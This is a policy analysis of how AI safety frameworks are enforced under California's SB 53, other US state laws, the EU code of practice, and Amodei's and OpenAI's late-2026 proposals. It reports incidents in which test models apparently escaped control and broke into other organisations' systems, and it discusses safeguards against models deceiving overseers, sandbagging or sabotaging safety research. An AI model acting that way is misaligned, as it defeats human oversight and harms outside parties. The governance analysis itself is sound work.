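In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model at the High level in cybersecurity, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

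The disputed clause concerns safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says they are needed only when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex lacks this autonomy and therefore did not need the safeguards.

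OpenAI's reading makes some sense. Its framework warns about models that can act alone for long periods and get past monitoring, and safeguards against misalignment matter most for such models. But OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. If the requirement depended on autonomy, OpenAI could have written that into the clause before it had a model to release. Calvin thinks the documents are unambiguous.

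The Midas Project also argues that OpenAI cannot prove the model lacks long-range autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI concedes it has no definitive test, and it relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, including that of its internal advisory group. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, such doubt would have required the safeguards. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, so the doubt doesn't show a breach.

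Nobody has publicly established that OpenAI broke the law. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have announced any finding about the model, and the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether OpenAI complied.

If the case reached a court, the good-faith exemption would cover misleading statements OpenAI had sincerely made, but not a failure to comply with its framework. A judge would still have to decide what the clause meant, and the Act has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. However, courts must interpret the Act itself "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which might lead a judge to favour the stricter reading of the clause.

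In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Like the first, this remains an allegation, but it should be easier to resolve because it depends on whether the promised documents are on the company's website.

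Both complaints show one benefit of the law. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with what it had published about its models, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish both. But a watchdog that finds a discrepancy can only complain publicly and hope that the Attorney General acts.

### The reward for vague promises

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it. A developer can meet this standard by promising less. If OpenAI had written that it would apply safeguards against misalignment "where appropriate", the Midas Project would have had almost no case. A company lawyer who read about the dispute would probably recommend adding such a phrase to the framework's next version.

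The statute has several provisions that push against this:

- A framework that omits one of the ten topics breaks the law. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly, legislators amended an earlier version of the bill to require capability thresholds. But a threshold such as "material uplift" probably satisfies the requirement.
- A developer that replaces a precise promise with a vague one must publish a justification if the change is material. This makes the change embarrassing, but the justification does not have to be good.
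- A company cannot safely describe a loose framework as a strict one, because the law forbids misleading claims about how it manages catastrophic risk.
- Each new model requires a public summary of the risk assessments, so outsiders can see some of what a vague promise meant in practice.

These provisions make silence and dishonesty riskier, but they give a developer little reason to choose "will" over "may".

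In May, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties. A company with two such documents could keep its ambitious promises in one and put only cautious ones in the document it presents as its framework under the law. The statute makes this harder because it defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. A court could therefore treat both documents as binding, whatever the company calls them.

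It is not clear whether frameworks have become vaguer since the law took effect. In 2026 xAI removed its numerical pass marks but strengthened its promise about acceptable risk, while Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause but began publishing much fuller risk reports.

These changes point in both directions, and the law may not have caused any of them. Some developers had already weakened their wording in 2025, and Anthropic attributed its change to competitors' behaviour, not a fear of prosecution. A better test would score the versions from just before the law took effect and a year after on the same criteria, as SaferAI did for the 2025 frameworks, and compare companies the law covers with those it doesn't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

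### Whether a million dollars deters

A developer that cares only about money will keep a promise if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that a court finds a breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the developer gains from the breach.

The maximum penalty for one violation should be compared with what a developer gains by breaking its promise, which is usually much less than its whole revenue. Compared with revenue, the penalty looks very small. Anthropic reported revenue of $47 billion a year in May 2026, and the maximum penalty equals about eleven minutes of that.

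Suppose a company of this size can release a model a week before its safeguards are ready, and doing so raises that week's revenue by 1%. If all the extra revenue is profit, the company gains about $9 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. If the chance of being found in violation were 50%, the state would need to prove more than 18 violations, each at the maximum penalty, to make the breach unprofitable on average. The statute does not define what counts as one violation. A prosecutor might count each missing safeguard or each day of non-compliance separately, while a defendant would argue that one release is one violation.

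A finding would also bring other costs. The company would pay lawyers, and its executives would have to explain the breach to business customers and regulators. Some customers and researchers might leave. Other states or private plaintiffs could use what came out in court. If L is the total of these losses, the condition becomes

p × (F + L) > G.

With a 50% chance of a finding and a fine of $1 million, L has to exceed only about $17 million, or less than 0.04% of the company's annual revenue. Losing a few large customers could easily cost that much. But if the chance of a finding is 1%, L has to exceed about $900 million, or nearly 2% of annual revenue.

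Tripling the fine would hardly change either result, though a much higher maximum, such as the share of worldwide turnover that European law allows, would matter more. The chance of a finding, p, matters much more than tripling the fine. Vague wording therefore helps a developer, because p is close to zero when nobody can prove that it broke a clause. Legislators who want SB 53 to deter breaches should probably focus less on the fine than on clear promises and ways to detect breaches.

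The calculation treats the company as one person who weighs money correctly. An executive may care more about winning a race than about a fine that shareholders pay, or may fear a public finding more than the calculation assumes. Many employees will follow a rule because it is the law, and SB 53 gives them a stronger argument in an internal dispute than a voluntary policy did.

### New York and Illinois

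Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's decisions on how to implement SB 53 will affect AI governance in other states and abroad. New York and Illinois already have similar laws. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act builds on California's law, and Illinois's SB 315 is the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

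| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Main difference | Makes a developer's own framework enforceable | Faster incident reports, within 72 hours, and a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations | Annual independent audits |
| Likely effect on deterrence | Makes some breaches illegal | Raises the penalty slightly | Raises the chance of detection |

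By the calculation above, Illinois's addition is the most useful of the three. Suppose outsiders would discover a particular breach 5% of the time, and an auditor with access to internal records would discover it 60% of the time. If prosecutors acted on every discovery and always won, the audit would increase the expected fine for the breach twelvefold without changing the fine itself.

However, an auditor can only hold a developer to what its framework says. A good auditor might report that a clause is too vague to check, which would embarrass the developer and give it a reason to be more precise. But a developer that chose and paid its own auditor could look for a less strict one.

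Annual audits are also slow for this industry. OpenAI's first High cyber rating and its first Critical one came about seven months apart, so an auditor could discover a missing safeguard after the developer had replaced the model. The finding would still help if the developer repeated the mistake with each release, but an embedded evaluator who checked continuously would catch it sooner.

The three legislators who wrote these laws seem to agree that the laws are not enough. In September 2026, they asked the leading companies to negotiate an independently verified pact on the pace of development, because technical progress was likely to move faster than government action. SB 53 also stops applying wherever federal law preempts it, a weakness that audits cannot fix.

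### Older laws and published promises

California sued OpenAI over the July break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but its caption does not mention SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

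The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November after a formal investigation and a subpoena in September. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

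Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit asks for $2,500 per violation. This is far below the maximum under SB 53, but the number of violations could be much larger. If a court counted only the 80 occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the total would be $200,000. If it instead counted each misled customer, a hypothetical ten million customers would bring the total to $25 billion. The fine per violation is therefore a poor guide to what a company might pay.

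The power to investigate may matter as much as the fine. The public learned the figure of 80 incidents from the complaint, which states that OpenAI admitted them to the Attorney General's office. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even a prosecutor with subpoena power will find it hard to check a developer's conduct.

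Consumer-protection law can also cover some vague promises that SB 53 cannot, because a claim can mislead people even if it is too loose for anyone to prove a breach. For example, a company that promises "robust monitoring" and then leaves its most dangerous tests unmonitored might not break any specific clause of its framework, but it could still have deceived its customers. The company would answer that the phrase was only general praise of its own work, which these laws usually permit.

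However, MLex (2026) reports that some observers think this kind of law may fit the July break-in badly, because the break-in came from an internal test of models that were not commercial products. Consumers who never used the unreleased models may not have relied on any promise about them. California's nuisance claim partly avoids this problem because it concerns danger to the public, not only deception of customers.

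Other states have acted too, though their actions vary a great deal in how closely they concern a framework.

| Action | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's two complaints about OpenAI's releases, February and September 2026 | SB 53 | Allegations, with no public finding |
| Letter from 15 attorneys general about the July break-in, August 2026 | Consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that OpenAI "may have violated" | A warning, not a lawsuit |
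| California's suit over the same break-in, November 2026 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | No ruling |
| Suits by at least eight states over harm to ChatGPT users | Includes alleged deception about the chatbot | Mostly unrelated to frameworks |

In the letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also told it to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could control them. This is understandable after the break-in, but a long halt would leave OpenAI unable to tell whether a model had reached its High or Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so that part of its framework would stop working.

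Holding executives personally liable is another way to increase deterrence. In one of the suits over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General asks the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to people in the state. SB 53 penalises only the developer, although OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety advisers. Personal liability would give him a much stronger reason to listen to them, but it might also make executives less willing to put their decisions in writing.

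Securities law could also apply to the same promises, although no case over a preparedness framework appears to have reached a court. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important to them, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. Suppose a listed company worth $2 trillion promises never to release a model without a certain safeguard, secretly releases one without it, and loses 5% of its market value, or $100 billion, when an attack reveals the truth. Damages of even a small fraction of that amount would far exceed any fine under SB 53, which does not count lost share value as harm.

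Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are all publicly traded and have published frameworks. The federal rule also covers private sales of shares, so staying private does not exempt a developer. But investors would have trouble showing that they bought shares because of a safety policy, and courts often treat statements of aspiration as too general to mislead investors. A company can also protect some predictions by attaching clear warnings. Securities lawyers therefore have the same reason as lawyers advising on SB 53 to prefer "we aim to" over "we will".

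## The European Union's code: a law that prescribes a framework's contents

California requires a developer to keep its commitments but lets it decide how much to commit to. The European Union goes further by specifying what a framework should contain. Its code of practice is voluntary, but it explains how to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory and carries far larger fines than California's law.

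### How a voluntary code gets its force

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale dangers that only the most capable models pose. It presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce these risks, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents.

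The code supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. The Commission says the code "does not impose obligations" of its own, but signing it gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

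A company can refuse to sign the code, or withdraw its signature at any time, but it will probably still have to explain how it complies with the Act by reference to the code. Signing does not fully protect a company either, because following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The fines are for breaching the Act, not the code, so a company that broke a commitment in the code could still argue that it had met its legal duty by other means.

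The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a year's grace for signatories acting in good faith. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has since 2 August 2026 been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

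In May 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $47 billion a year. For a company of that size, the maximum fine of 3% would be about $1.4 billion, roughly 1,400 times California's maximum for a single violation. An early launch that gained such a company $9 million would lose money on average if it carried even a 1% chance of the full fine. The penalty is large enough to matter, though actual fines would probably be well below the maximum.

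### What the code requires of a framework

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must address four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it must define risk tiers, the Code's term for capability thresholds. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must lie beyond what the current model can do.

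A company can no longer omit any of these subjects. Anthropic's published policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's framework has none for manipulation. Both companies signed the code, so the frameworks they give the AI Office should cover these dangers even if their better-known policies do not.

The company must also "justify" how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five existing frameworks with international risk management standards and found that companies often leave their reasons for choosing a threshold implicit, while the standards require them to justify the choice. (Ziosi also helped draft the code.) A justification would help readers judge whether a threshold is in the right place, but it need not contain any numbers. The company must estimate the probability and severity of harm,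 and the code accepts "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" as an estimate.

On conservatism, the code requires a "safety margin", its term for a safety buffer. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that someone gets around the safeguards. The code does not specify the margin's size, only that it must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The word "appropriate" is better here than in a company's own policy, because the code defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. G42's promise to seek advice "as deemed appropriate", for example, depends only on G42's own judgment.

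Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and explain their assumptions. They must outline in advance the safeguards that each tier will require. If a company expects to reach the next tier in eight months but knows that the safeguards will take a year to build, putting both facts in one document makes the problem hard to ignore. A forecast should also expose gaps like OpenAI's missing standard for its Critical level. However, a forecast can be a range of dates, which a company could make too wide to be useful.

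Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess it again. They must also act when they can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. Google DeepMind's statement that its response "may involve" a pause would not satisfy this rule.

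The rule has no competitor clause. Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause in February 2026 but remains a signatory, so on paper it still promises the EU that it will not proceed while the risk is unacceptable. But Anthropic decides what is acceptable, and it could conclude that a danger is tolerable because rivals would create it anyway. The AI Office would at least see the argument, because by the time a model goes on sale, the company must normally send the office an unredacted Model Report. The report must include "a detailed justification" for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, which makes it close to a safety case. If the office has an interim version and thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before officials have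 all the evidence.

### Outside evaluators and changes to the text

Signatories must test the model themselves and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it. The evaluators should receive adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The evaluators also keep control over the publication of their findings. This is an advance, because none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had promised it.

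A company can skip the outside tests if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. Few organisations can do this work, so companies may use the second exemption often. They must then count the missing tests as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This should make a release harder to justify, though the company again decides how much harder.

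Companies can still rewrite their frameworks without the AI Office's approval, but for each change they must record "how and why" they made it and give the office the full new text within five business days. The framework must be final at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. That rule appears among the requirements for creating a framework, not for updating one, so it is unclear whether it would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4.

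The public sees less of a framework than the AI Office does. The code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information. A watchdog group like the Midas Project would have less information if it relied only on what the code requires companies to publish.

### OpenAI's thresholds against the rule on tiers

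The Future of Life Institute has compared five published frameworks with Measure 4.1, the part of the code that covers tiers and safety margins. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is the most useful example because the company does not appear to have replaced it. The institute found that the framework's thresholds describe dangerous abilities in words, that OpenAI has not explained how it chose these thresholds, and that they are not clearly linked to particular tests.

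OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. The last column of the table below gives hypothetical changes that would bring this threshold into line with the code.

| Measure 4.1 | OpenAI's High threshold | What OpenAI could write |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable tier | "Meaningful" assistance, with no test or result attached | Novices using the model score at least twice as high in a named trial as novices using the tools of 2021 |
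| Reasons why the tier keeps risk acceptable | No explanation of how OpenAI chose it | Evidence that real danger begins at about a doubling |
| A safety margin | No rule that a doubtful result counts as a crossing | Safeguards begin at 1.5 times, with a list of the testing errors this allows for |

OpenAI might reply that it already complies. The code does not define "measurable", so a company could argue that a panel of experts can measure whether assistance is meaningful. The institute's paraphrase of the rule, "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", is stricter than the original, which requires measurable capability tiers and makes risk estimates within them optional. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework for its legal duties, and an unredacted version could contain more precise tiers than the public has seen.

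Numbers alone would not be enough. xAI's 2025 framework was the only one of the five with pass marks for misuse and loss of control, but the institute found that xAI had not tied them to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. The code requires a description of the safeguards for each tier. xAI's June 2026 version has risk tiers and safety margins, which are the code's terms. The published text omits their values, but the AI Office may have received them.

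### Who signed, and what the others objected to

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. It listed xAI separately, for the safety chapter alone. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored, six signed in full and five (Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Magic and Naver) are not on the list. The first list had no Chinese companies, as TechInformed pointed out, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were still missing a year later.

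Meta refused to sign the code. According to Euronews, it objected that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking "the wrong path on AI". Meta must still obey the Act, but it gives up the legal certainty that, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), signatories enjoy.

xAI complained of requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and of "over-reach" on copyright, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. But it aimed these complaints at the other parts of the Act and the code, and it signed the chapter that governs its framework. The industry's resistance to the safety requirements in particular is therefore narrower than the headlines suggested.

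The objection about rigidity is fairly weak for this chapter, because companies choose their own tiers, can replace many of the listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same purpose, and can describe risk in words. Writing the document is not very hard, since METR (2025) has published a free template based mainly on the code. The testing and reporting are more burdensome. A company that spends 20 business days looking for an evaluator and another 20 on the tests has used about eight weeks, which is a long time in a close race, although it can do other work on the model in the meantime.

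A statement by the drafters, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, partly supports the objection about burden. The drafters say they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies at the frontier. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, most of them well behind the most capable. A company with an ordinary model would then have to follow, or contest, rules meant for the most dangerous ones. The drafters wanted the Commission to update the threshold or add tests based on capability. Either would be better than weakening the requirements for everyone.

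AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would probably make companies' practices safer. The public evidence is as mixed as it is for California's law. Anthropic's new risk reports resemble the Model Reports that the code requires, but Anthropic and xAI also weakened promises after signing. These changes came before the Commission could impose fines, so they are poor evidence of how companies will behave now that it can.

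### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to an undisclosed group of companies and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Most of the widely reported "more than thirty" companies therefore seem to have received questions about data and copyright, not preparedness.

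These requests are a preliminary step, but a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests, and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A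 Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone over these incidents.

The code appears to cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which California's reporting rule probably did not. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. But the Act may not apply to the test in which the break-in began. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

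On the official's reading, a company has no enforceable duty to contain a model under test until the containment has failed, which is awkward for a law about preventing harm. The code covers the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release, but this may not help the Commission, which has always said that the code adds nothing to the Act.

The Commission could answer that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as Bloomberg's sources suggest they might. It could also point out that the code treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market in July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the unguarded copy in its test was a separate research project. The companies could contest either argument in court, and the ruling would decide whether the strictest parts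 of the code have legal force before a model is released.

### The company still chooses the tier

Suppose two companies build equally capable models, each of which triples a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task. One company set its tier at a doubling of that chance, and the other at a fivefold increase. Both tiers are measurable, and both companies have written a justification and allowed a small margin. The first company must add safeguards, while the second may release its model without adding any. Both have followed the code unless the AI Office rejects the second company's justification.

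CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies set their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that fixing the tiers in advance prevents them from adjusting that level just before a release. Fixing the tiers discourages late changes but doesn't rule them out. A company that moved a tier at the last minute would have to explain the change to a regulator, which is more embarrassing than changing a private rule, but the company could make the change first and send the explanation five business days later.

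A signatory may weaken its tier for cyberattacks, but while it remains a signatory it cannot remove the tier, drop the safety margin, or stop reporting to the AI Office, because the code requires all three. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both deleted or relaxed parts of their voluntary frameworks without needing anyone else's consent. The code's requirements can also change, but the AI Office runs the reviews, which it must hold at least every two years. A signatory that dislikes the new version still has to satisfy the Act.

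Whether the outline leads to demanding thresholds depends on how well officials can challenge what companies send them. In 2025 the drafters thought the AI Office was badly understaffed. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with higher pay and faster hiring, and they wanted a separate team to follow frontier developments. The Commission is now building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment. With its own test results, the AI Office could tell the second company that a fivefold tier was too high, instead of having to accept or reject the company's account of its own model.

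## Proposals of November 2026 for limits on all developers

California lets developers write their own frameworks, and Europe lets them choose their own risk tiers. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading developers instead proposed limits for all developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a US federal law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared industry standards. Both companies had recently held back work for safety reasons, and a developer that does this alone risks losing its lead to a less careful rival.

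### Amodei's five principles

Amodei calls his plan "an early outline". HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) is a hostile column, but it summarises the five principles in detail:

- Risk assessment: a company would assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators.
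- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run if it found the risk unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit assessors with access like that of an employee. They could be officials or licensed private organisations.
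- A speed limit: for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- Pacing: an agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that each requires. It would block a model that passed a threshold without them, even if no harm was imminent.

The plan covers models under development, including internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Existing law may not cover such tests.

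Risk assessments are probably the easiest part to game. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic already has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, alongside its better-known policy. An embedded evaluator could compare such a document with what the staff do. Amodei models this on bank supervision, in which officials examine a bank's internal records instead of relying on its public accounts. An evaluator with similar access might have noticed in July that OpenAI was running a dangerous test without monitoring. But evaluators can only report what they find, so the agency's power to block a model matters just as much.

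### What a waiting period would do

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei thinks current models cannot do this but may be able to soon.

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to get from one model to the next. Without a waiting period, the newest model can help develop the next one for all 120 days.

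| Wait | Share of the 120 days in which the newest model can help | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 88% | 26 |
| 60 days | 50% | 6 |
| 90 days | 25% | 4 |

Older models can help throughout, so the wait would slow today's research by less than the middle column suggests. The wait would matter more if automation cut the 120 days to 20. A 90-day wait would then reduce the number of times a year the newest model could help build its successor from 18 to about four. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

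Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits would still allow progress that is "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The arithmetic supports him. Anthropic took about 134 days to get from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, a pace of fewer than three such steps a year, while a 60-day wait would allow six. However, Yoon goes too far in claiming that nothing in the plan would stop a dramatic acceleration, because the agency could lengthen the wait or block a model under the pacing principle.

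The wait also depends on what counts as "significantly more capable", because a developer could train a series of slightly better models without triggering the rule. Amodei would probably exempt work on alignment and security, which is sensible, but someone would have to decide whether the exemption covers a project that makes a model both safer and more capable.

### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

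OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles. There should be limits on how far AI surpasses people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

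OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens.

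A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better on both measures.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for this measure and publishes some of the company's scores. The middle column below shows those scores as probabilities, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

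| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", which he cannot predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's chain of thought. He does not propose a value for the limit.

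A perplexity limit does not require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will come next, and this is the best argument for it. A fall in perplexity is a sign that a model may have gained abilities nobody has thought to test for, which a test for a single ability such as hacking would miss. Developers can also measure perplexity during training. A perplexity limit could therefore be more conservative than a threshold for one known danger.

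Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. One is that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, because developers use different test texts and training data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760. The loss per token is 0.76 if one developer's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 0.84 if the other's divides it into 900 longer ones.

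Microsoft has shown that companies can get round this problem if they cooperate. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Microsoft's announcement that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, using the same method of dividing text. But the test set is OpenAI's internal code, so other companies need OpenAI's permission to repeat the measurement. If OpenAI shared the set widely, a developer could train on it and get a misleadingly good score.

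A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses gains made after initial training, including those from longer reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. OpenAI does not specify the "other evaluations" that would have to detect such gains.

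Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about 17%. Equal steps in the score may therefore represent very different gains in ability, which makes it hard to decide where the next limit should be.

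### What each proposal specifies

| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A wait of 60 to 90 days | No value for any limit |
| Tests | Four areas of danger, without named tests or pass marks | Perplexity, unnamed other evaluations and a demonstration that people can monitor the model |
| Deadlines | Assessment before training or internal use | Safeguards before each threshold, with no dates |
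| Who sets the thresholds | A qualified agency, such as the AI safety body at NIST | Developers through shared standards, and ultimately "society" |

Amodei's plan is more specific about procedure, and OpenAI's about how to measure progress. Two outsiders could agree on whether 60 days had passed, or on a model's perplexity if they used the same test set. But neither plan specifies when a model has become too capable for its safeguards.

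Altman acknowledges that his proposal is "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Earlier in the year, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had already criticized a previous OpenAI proposal for being far more detailed about overriding state laws than about thresholds, measurement or assessors. An agency could start with minimum thresholds like those Anterola and colleagues derived for cyberattacks, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

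### Who could stop a developer

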